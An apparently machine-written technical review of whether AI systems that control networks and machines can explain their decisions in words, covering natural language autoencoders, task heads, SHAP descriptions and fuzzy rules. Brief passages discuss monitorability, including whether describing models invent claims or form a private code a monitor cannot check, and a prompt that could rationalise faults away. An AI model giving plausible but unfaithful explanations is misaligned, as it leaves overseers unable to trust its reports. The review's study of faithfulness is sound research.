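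Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstructing a vector from a text shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the vector. The text need not be true. In principle, it need not even be readable, because training could lead both models to use "purple" for 50 hertz. To keep the text in ordinary English, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both models on written summaries and penalise the describing model for departing from that style.

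*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in four released systems, 76% to 93% of the claims in the descriptions were contradicted or unsupported by the text the model had processed. Even so, another language model could use the descriptions to pick the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. When the researchers trained their own versions, invented claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved.

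In one case, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description contained the wrong names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". Some of these resemble the real surname, which may help the reconstructing model. The percentages of unsupported claims may include accurate reports of what a model plans to write next, since the text so far wouldn't support those either, but that can't explain the false names.

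*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested the difference between identifying a vector and describing it correctly, using one system's reconstructing model as the judge. The right description won all 320 comparisons with descriptions of hidden states from other conversations. Against versions that differed in a single false claim, it won only 60.2% of the time over 35 cases, which is within chance. Rewording the descriptions had little effect on reconstruction, so the two models had not developed a private code. For the pump, a similar system might reliably distinguish one recording from another, yet fail to distinguish a description that gives 50 hertz from one that gives 80.

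Lek and colleagues address this by training the second model to learn which range of vectors fits a description, instead of reconstructing a single vector. In their tests, this kept most of the gain in useful information and limited the growth of invented claims. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims with other changes, including using several layers and positions. All their test results improved early in training, but long training can worsen some results on auditing tasks, so a rising reconstruction score is a poor guide to when to stop training.

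For sensor data, researchers could avoid training a second model. A program could build a new series from the description, and the original encoder could turn it into a vector. If the description is "steady vibration at 50 hertz", the new vector should be closer to the original vector than one for an 80-hertz series. This would test the stated frequency against a close alternative, which the usual score doesn't do. It would work only for claims that the program can turn into data, so it couldn't check the claim about the worn bearing.

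### Changing the vibration frequency

A counterfactual test changes one property of the data and compares the descriptions before and after. Suppose the pump vibrates at 50 hertz and the verbaliser, which receives only the encoder's vectors, writes "a steady vibration near 50 hertz, caused by a worn bearing". The researchers change the frequency to 80 hertz and keep the vibration strength, noise and recording length the same.

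| New description | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| "A steady vibration near 80 hertz, caused by a worn bearing" | The stated frequency depends on the data; the bearing may be a stock phrase |
| "A steady vibration near 50 hertz, caused by a worn bearing" | The encoder lost the frequency, or the verbaliser ignored it |
| "An irregular vibration near 80 hertz, caused by a loose mounting" | The stated frequency depends on the data, but the verbaliser also changed a claim about regularity, which stayed the same |

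If the description stays the same when the frequency changes from 50 to 80 hertz, a simple classifier can help find the cause. If the classifier can distinguish the vectors for the two frequencies, the information reached the verbaliser, which failed to report it. The researchers should also repeat the test with many frequencies and several sampled descriptions, since the descriptions for one pair could differ by chance. They should then change only the strength and check that the stated frequency stays the same.

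Even a perfect result shows only that the verbaliser can read the frequency. The system that monitors the pump might raise an alarm based on the strength of the vibration instead. To test whether the system uses the frequency, researchers also have to look at its output, for example by checking whether the alarm changes when the frequency changes or when they edit the vectors directly.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did the second of these with text. While Claude was writing a rhyming couplet, the description of its hidden state indicated that it planned to end the line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, reconstructed a vector from each version and added the difference to the hidden state. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. For the pump, the same procedure would change "50 hertz" to "80 hertz" in the description and add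 the difference between the reconstructed vectors to the soft tokens.

A change in the output would show that this direction in the vector space can influence the system, but not that the original description was right. Šekrst and Geld point out that the added vector encodes the edited wording, so it could act on the model like a new instruction. Adding the difference between the encoder's own vectors for 50 and 80 hertz would avoid part of this problem, because computing that difference doesn't require a description. If this changes the alarm as well as the description, the verbaliser's output describes a property that the system uses.

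## Can a system that outputs forecasts or control actions still explain them in words?

A verbaliser can describe what a vector contains, but operators usually want to know why a system made a particular decision. Many hybrid systems for networks and machines can't output a reason, because engineers have replaced the language head with a task head.

Suppose a base station has 100 MHz of bandwidth to divide between a stadium and an office district. Every 200 milliseconds, a controller reads each area's queued data, signal quality and number of users, then outputs two numbers, the bandwidth for each area. One evening it gives 70 MHz to the stadium and 30 MHz to the offices, and an engineer asks why.

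### NetLLM and the networking head

*NetLLM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adapts Llama2-7B to three tasks: predicting where the viewer of a 360-degree video will look, choosing the quality of the next segment of a streamed video, and scheduling jobs on a computing cluster. Each kind of data has its own encoder, such as a small convolutional network for recent download speeds and a graph neural network for the dependencies between jobs. A linear layer maps each encoder's output to soft tokens of 4,096 numbers each. The language model's original weights stay frozen, but training also updates added LoRA weights, which amount to 0.31% of the total.

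Wu and colleagues replace the language head, the model's output layer, with a linear task head that they call a networking head. For streaming, it gives a probability for each available bitrate, such as 750, 2,850 or 4,300 kilobits per second, and the system chooses the most probable bitrate.

They made this change because text was slow and unreliable. When they trained Llama2 to write its predicted viewing directions as text, some answers contained stray characters or lacked values. Answers took up to 3.84 seconds, but the deadline was one second. A language head needs a pass through the model for every token, while a networking head gives the whole answer after one pass. With a networking head, Llama2-7B takes about 0.1 to 0.3 seconds per answer, and the smaller OPT-1.3B about 0.04 seconds. Only the smaller model would reliably meet the base station's 200-millisecond deadline.

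A networking head for bandwidth could also guarantee valid answers. It would compute a score s for each area and turn the scores into shares:

shareᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

The shares always add up to 1. For example, scores of 0.85 for the stadium and 0 for the offices give 70% and 30%. A valid split can still be a bad one, since the formula also allows 99% and 1%.

This design produces no text for the engineer to read. Restoring the original language head would produce words, but training has adjusted the encoder and the LoRA weights only to improve the numerical output, so the words might be unrelated to the split.

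Even a faithful explanation might not resemble an engineer's reasoning. For streaming and scheduling, Wu and colleagues trained the model on recorded decisions of existing algorithms. They labelled each decision with the sum of the rewards from that moment on,

R_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_T.

The model learns which action goes with a given state and total reward, and engineers then specify a high total when they use it. A bandwidth controller trained this way might choose a 70/30 split because similar splits came before high totals in the training records. The explanation "The stadium has a long queue" might not be the actual reason for the choice, even though it would sound like a better one.

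NetLLM outperformed the existing methods on all three tasks. For example, it cut the average job completion time by 6.8–41.3%. Wu and colleagues leave explaining its behaviour to future work.

### A frozen model between two trained parts

Sohaib and colleagues give a general form for systems of this kind with a fully frozen language model:

Z = φ_pre(θ, I; α), E = M(Z), x̂ = φ_post(E; β).

Here θ is the state of the network, I is a set of written instructions, M is the frozen model and x̂ is the decision. Training adjusts only α and β, the weights of the encoder and the decoder (the task head), to minimise the average squared error

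L(α, β) = (1/N) Σₙ ‖x̂⁽ⁿ⁾ − x̄⁽ⁿ⁾‖²,

where x̄ is the target decision, which could come from a conventional optimiser. If the target for the base station is (70, 30) and the system outputs (64, 36), the squared error is 6² + 6² = 72. The targets contain no reasons, so a system can reach zero error without being able to put any into words.

Their main example is beam prediction. A base station with many antennas can aim its signal in a fixed set of directions, called beams, and has to predict the best ones for a moving user. An encoder turns the user's recent beams and angles into soft tokens for a frozen GPT-2. Engineers place a written prompt before these tokens to describe how beams behave, state the task and summarise recent trends. A linear decoder then outputs the index numbers of the predicted beams. A person can read the prompt, but it doesn't explain why the system chose those beams.

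Sohaib and colleagues compared this system with an LSTM, a much smaller network for processing sequences. The GPT-2 system took 4.73 milliseconds per prediction, compared with 1.74 for the LSTM, and used 950 MB of memory, 38 times the LSTM's 25 MB. Both were fast enough to make a new prediction every 16 milliseconds. In simulations, the GPT-2 system chose beams closer to the best possible ones, especially when predicting further ahead, but it did not explain its choices.

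*Large Language Models as Abstract Feature Enhancers for Time-series-based Fault Diagnosis* (Minami, Ji and Lee, 2025) uses a small frozen language model, DistilBERT, only to enrich features. A convolutional network condenses three pressure signals from a rock drill into 561 numbers, and an adapter turns these into one soft token. The token passes through DistilBERT, and a task head then chooses among 11 fault classes.

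Adding DistilBERT raised accuracy on an unseen drill from 79.2% to 81.1%. For a fair comparison, the version without it kept the adapter and simply bypassed the language model. But accuracy varied widely over the 15 runs of each version, with standard deviations of 12 to 13 percentage points. If the runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.130² + 0.120²) / √15 ≈ 0.046,

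or 4.6 points, more than twice the gain. Much of the variation probably comes from which drill supplied the training data, so comparing the versions run by run would be a more sensitive test.

Minami and colleagues credit the gain to abstract knowledge that DistilBERT learned from text. They did not test DistilBERT with random weights, so the extra layers alone might have helped. They also note that a single soft token may not make full use of attention.

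### Does knowledge of language help?

These systems could more plausibly explain their decisions in words if the frozen model used its knowledge of language to make them. The best-known test of whether it does is *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* (Tan, Merrill and colleagues, 2024), which studied three forecasting systems built on language models. Time-LLM, whose text prototypes turned out to be unreadable, keeps its language model fully frozen. CALF adapts GPT-2 with LoRA, and OneFitsAll trains only a few parts of GPT-2, including its position embeddings.

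The researchers made three simpler versions of each system. The first had no language model, so the encoded series went straight to the final layer. The second replaced the language model with a single attention layer, and the third replaced it with a single transformer block (attention plus a feed-forward network). Both replacements started with random weights and were trained with the rest of the system.

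Time-LLM, CALF and OneFitsAll were each compared with three simpler versions on 13 datasets, using two measures of error. A simpler version did best in all 26 comparisons for Time-LLM, 22 for CALF and 19 for OneFitsAll. These counts make the language models look worse than they are, because there were three simpler versions for each original. If all four versions were equally good, a simpler one would come first by chance in 19 or 20 of the 26 comparisons, so OneFitsAll's result is what we would expect if its language model made no difference.

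Removing the language model from Time-LLM lowered the mean absolute error of its forecasts on eight datasets and raised it on five. Replacing the language model with one transformer block lowered the error on ten datasets, raised it on two and left it unchanged on one.

Time-LLM also did worse in these reruns than in its original publication on almost every measure. Compared with the published errors, which cover eight of the datasets, the best simpler version has lower error in only 5 of 16 comparisons and ties in two. Results from separate studies aren't strictly comparable, but this makes it less certain that the simpler versions are more accurate. It's clearer that they come close to Time-LLM's accuracy at a tiny fraction of its size.

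Tan and colleagues also gave the language models random weights before training the forecasters and found no effect on accuracy. This test is the most direct evidence against a role for language, because it removes the pretraining but keeps the architecture. The language models also didn't help when only 10% of the training data was available. Tan and colleagues still recommend language models for time-series tasks that also involve text.

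A later survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), calls the evidence mixed. It warns that researchers who remove a language model and also change the encoder, preprocessing or amount of tuning are testing a different system. This objection applies less to Tan and colleagues, who kept the other parts, than to the comparison of GPT-2 with an LSTM for beam prediction.

For networking, Wu and colleagues found the opposite. When they gave Llama2-7B random weights and trained it from scratch on each of their three tasks, performance fell sharply on all of them. Versions of OPT with more than 1 billion weights matched or beat the best specialised networks, while one with 0.35 billion did worse than every existing streaming method they compared.

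The tasks differ from forecasting, which may explain some of the disagreement. But training 7 billion random weights also takes a lot of data, and the streaming task had only 235 recordings of network speed for training. Tan and colleagues replaced the language model with a small trained network while keeping the encoder and head, but Wu and colleagues did not try this. Their test shows that pretrained weights are a much better starting point than random ones for a model of this size, but not that knowing what words mean contributes anything.

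Pretraining on text may teach general skills, such as continuing a pattern, that also work on queues and download speeds. Wu and colleagues credit abilities such as planning and finding patterns. A bandwidth controller could use such a skill to anticipate a growing queue without connecting it to the word "queue". To separate the effect of general skills from that of knowing what words mean, researchers could pretrain a model of the same size on artificial sequences that have patterns but no meaning.

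### Ways to restore words

Engineers could avoid the problem by writing the measurements out as text, as researchers have done with graphs, and having a language model write the decision. However, generating each answer would usually take too long for the base station. The designs below keep a fast numerical output and get the explanation from another source.

| Source of the words | Example for the 70/30 split | What the words cover | What they leave out |
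|---|---|---|---|
| A language head beside the task head | "The stadium has the longer queue." | Information in the hidden states that both heads share | How the task head turns it into 70 and 30 |
| A slow language model that sets a policy | "Favour the stadium until the match ends." | The general plan | The fast controller's adjustments |
| A description of feature attributions | "The stadium's queue added 14 MHz." | Each measurement's estimated effect on this decision | The computation that produced the effect |
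| An explanation from outside evidence | "Tonight's match will raise demand." | Why a forecast is plausible | Everything inside the forecaster |
| A description of fitted rules | "If the stadium's queue is long, give it about 70 MHz." | The approximate link between measurements and decisions | Cases where the rules and the controller disagree |

### Keeping both heads

Engineers could train both heads on the same hidden states with a combined loss,

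L = L_task + λ L_text,

where λ sets how much the text matters. The task head would output the split at once, and the language head would write only when an engineer asked. No published study appears to have tested this design for network control.

The task head and the language head can share hidden states and still use different information. Suppose the last hidden state is (8, 5), where the first number reflects the stadium's queue and the second its signal quality. The task head might use only the second number and the language head only the first. The system would then choose the split based on signal quality but write "the stadium has a long queue." Shortening the queue while keeping the signal the same would reveal the mismatch, because the text would change but the split would not.

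The training explanations would also need a source. A conventional optimiser's output can show which limits shaped its solution, and a program could turn this into a sentence such as "the offices received their guaranteed minimum of 30 MHz". That sentence would accurately describe how the optimiser reached its solution, but a network trained to copy the solution may reach it in another way.

In the closest published test, one language head produces both the action and the explanation. Østensen, Mino Calero and colleagues (2026) had five language models control the temperature of a box with a heater and a fan. Every 60 seconds, a model received the temperatures as text and output a heater setting, a fan command and an explanation. Small models often got the effects of the heater and fan wrong or reasoned inconsistently. The two largest, Qwen-3 14B and GPT-4o, followed the target temperature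 accurately and gave coherent explanations that fitted the physics.

Østensen and colleagues warn that these plausible explanations may not be faithful. An explanation can influence an action only if the system writes it before acting, but then the controller has to wait for the text.

A wait of a few seconds is harmless for a heater that changes once a minute, but too long for the base station. Compressing the model only partly solves this. Sohaib and colleagues used a 9-billion-weight version of Gemma2 to choose sites for base stations, and each answer took about 1.7 seconds. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 cut this to 0.9 seconds, but the share of valid answers fell from 100% to 89%.

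### A slow language model and a fast controller

Engineers can also split the work by speed, with a slower language model advising a faster controller. *LLM-hRIC* (Bao, Yun and colleagues, 2025) simulates a mobile network in which three large base stations each divide their transmission power among six small ones. Every two seconds, an unmodified Llama-3.1-8B reads a written summary of the whole network, including average signal strength and interference, and proposes a division of power. Every 200 milliseconds, a small controller at each large station decides the division using the proposal and local measurements. The language model takes less than 1.5 seconds per proposal, and the controller takes less than 0.07 milliseconds per decision.

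The controller learns by trial and error, in three phases. If p° is the proposal and pᵈ the controller's own choice, the power division p is

| Phase | Division used |
|---|---|
| Exploration | p = p° + noise |
| Blending | p = w p° + (1 − w) pᵈ, with w falling from 1 to 0 |
| Independent control | p = pᵈ |

Suppose the language model proposes 60 MHz of bandwidth for the stadium and the controller would choose 80 MHz. If the weight on the language model's proposal, w, is 0.5, the stadium gets 70 MHz. By the end of training, w is 0 and the stadium gets 80 MHz.

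In the simulations, the guided controllers achieved higher total data rates than controllers that had explored with random noise. Bao and colleagues attribute the advantage to better starting policies, which make exploration more efficient. The proposals might therefore help mainly during training. The finished controller still receives the proposal as an input, but they don't report how much it affects the decision.

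The proposals are readable, but each is a list of six numbers without reasons. Engineers could ask the language model to add a sentence such as "favour the stadium until the match ends". At best, this would explain the proposal, but not the ten or so decisions the controller makes before the next one. If the controller raised the stadium's share from 60 to 80 MHz because the signal in the offices had faded, the sentence would not explain why the controller reallocated a fifth of the bandwidth.

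A written policy would explain more if the controller had to follow it. Sohaib and colleagues describe designs that turn a language model's policy into limits, rewards or settings for the fast controller. If the policy required the stadium's share to stay between 55 and 65 MHz, it would fully explain that range, but the controller's choice within it would need another explanation. A tighter range would leave the controller less freedom to respond to sudden changes. Engineers could measure the policy's effect by changing it while holding the local measurements fixed and checking how much the split changes.

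### Describing feature attributions

Another option is to leave the numerical model unchanged, use a separate method to estimate what drove its decision, and have a language model put the result into words. A common method, SHAP, divides the difference between a model's typical output and its actual output among the input features. The table shows the stadium's share when typical values replace one or both of its measurements.

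| Actual measurements used | Stadium's share |
|---|---|
| None | 50 MHz |
| Queue only | 60 MHz |
| Signal only | 52 MHz |
| Both | 70 MHz |

A feature's SHAP value is its average effect over every order in which the features could be added:

queue: ½ [(60 − 50) + (70 − 52)] = 14 MHz

signal: ½ [(52 − 50) + (70 − 60)] = 6 MHz.

The queue and the signal together account for the full 20 MHz. Alone, the queue adds only 10 MHz and the signal only 2, so the remaining 8 appear only when both are present. The explanation "The queue added 14 MHz" hides this joint effect, which a separate interaction value can show.

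In *Generative Explainability for Next-Generation Networks*, Rezaei, Ayoub and colleagues (2026) gave both kinds of value to the language model DeepSeek-R1. Their numerical model, which consists of decision trees, predicts the error rate of a planned optical connection from 12 features, such as the path's length. The language model has no part in this prediction.

Two experts judged descriptions of 40 predictions. They rated 97.5% as correct, compared with 96.3% when a simpler prompt gave the language model only the ordinary SHAP values, a difference of one judgement out of 80 for each method. The average usefulness rating rose more clearly, from 3.77 to 4.38 out of 5. The new prompt also contained more detailed instructions, so the interaction values may not explain all of the improvement.

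A description counted as "correct" if it matched the SHAP output. The experts did not test whether the SHAP output described the model well, so a "correct" description could repeat an error in that output. SHAP estimates how features affect the model's prediction, which may differ from how they affect the real network. Since the prompt asks for practical ways to lower the error rate, the advice could fail even when the description is accurate.

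Under another instruction in the prompt, if a feature's effect contradicts expert knowledge, the language model must look for a cause in the interaction values and revise its conclusion. This could hide faults from engineers who are looking for them. Suppose a training error makes the controller give the stadium less bandwidth when its queue grows. The language model might find an interaction that makes this look sensible.

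SHAP would also be slow for a system like NetLLM. With twelve measurements, an exact calculation needs a run for each of the 2¹² = 4,096 combinations, even if only one typical value stands in for each measurement left out. At 0.1 to 0.3 seconds per run, that takes about 7 to 20 minutes. Approximations need fewer runs, but the method would still suit reviewing past decisions better than supervising live ones.

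### Explaining a forecast from outside evidence

The base station might also forecast demand before dividing the bandwidth. In *Using LLMs for Explainable, Data-Driven Insight Generation from Time Series*, Mundhra, Sato dos Santos and Benedikt (2026) describe a way to explain such forecasts in words, and test it on a share index and freight prices. A language model first extracts causes, such as unemployment, that analysts cited in old reports. The system then finds recent data or news for each cause, and a language model writes an explanation connecting this evidence to the forecast.

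The evaluation covers readability, logical consistency and persuasiveness. When o3, a reasoning model, wrote the explanations, a judging model rated them at least as persuasive as the analysts' in every comparison, though there were only five. When the smaller GPT-4o-mini wrote them, the judge preferred the analysts' explanations 70% of the time. In another test, adding summaries of trends and cycles in the data lowered the rate of contradictions from 0.087 to 0.065.

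Mundhra and colleagues do not study the forecaster, and none of these measures concerns it. Two forecasters with the same output would get the same explanation, even if they produced that output in different ways. If the base station's system predicts high demand because demand rises every Saturday, the explanation could still cite tonight's match. That claim might be true and useful to the engineer, but the engineer would not learn from it that the system will fail to predict the extra demand from a match on a Tuesday. Researchers could supply a deliberately wrong forecast to see whether the explanation is just as persuasive.

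### Readable rules and borderline cases

Rules that imitate the controller say more about it. Yin, Lam and Watson (2026), in *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation*, sample a controller's decisions and fit IF-THEN rules to them. For the base station, a rule might begin "IF the stadium's queue is long AND its signal is good" and end with a simple formula for the stadium's share. The rules are fuzzy, so a state can match several of them to different degrees, and the prediction is a weighted average:

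û(x) = Σₙ ωₙ(x) fₙ(x),

where fₙ is the formula of rule n and ωₙ is how strongly the state x matches it. If one rule gives 72 MHz with a weight of 0.75 and another gives 60 with a weight of 0.25, the prediction is 69 MHz. The controller's actual choice was 70, so in this case the rules miss by 1 MHz.

Small errors in the rules can add up, because each split affects the queues that the controller reads next. Yin and colleagues therefore also run the whole system twice, once with the controller and once with the rules, and adjust the rules to bring the two runs closer together. A language model then turns the rules and the estimated importance of each measurement into a report. Yin and colleagues tested the method on a balancing pendulum and a small robot that avoids obstacles.

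Every word in a fuzzy rule has an exact meaning, since a formula defines to what degree a given queue counts as "long". An ordinary sentence may lose this precision. Martí-Pérez, Bontveit and colleagues, in *LLMs as Verbal Translation Layer for TSC Explanations*, studied the consequences with 20 people, most of them computer science students. The researchers gave GPT-5.1 plots of three typical series for each class that a time-series classifier had assigned, and asked it for short rules to tell the classes apart. Each participant then predicted the classifier's answers for new series, in one task with only the typical series and in another with the rules as well.

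| Dataset | Accuracy without rules | Accuracy with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Chinatown | 79.8% | 93.0% |
| ECG200 (heart signals) | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| Both | 78.4% | 86.1% |

On the heart signals, the rules barely improved accuracy, but participants' average confidence rose from 2.7 to 4.1 out of 5. An operator in that position would trust predictions more without much better reason to.

The Chinatown rules described one part of the series with approximate numbers, such as early values below about 0.1. The rules for heart signals described several parts and used phrases such as "often", "tends to" and "sharp". In interviews, participants complained mainly about vague wording near the boundary between classes. The heart signals are also harder to tell apart, so the wording may not explain the whole difference. GPT-5.1's rules for them also varied considerably between attempts, and participants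 saw the best of three sets.

The rules come from examples of the classifier's answers, so they describe which series get which label, not how the classifier computes the label. Even a participant who predicts every answer correctly might be using a different feature from the classifier.

Suppose the base station's controller switches from an even split to 70/30 when the stadium's queue exceeds 50 megabytes. The explanation "favour the stadium when its queue is long" lets an engineer predict the split at 5 or 500 megabytes, but not at 48. Including the threshold fixes this simple case. If the threshold depends on the signal and the number of users, an exact rule soon becomes too long to use, and the engineer needs the controller's numbers alongside the words.
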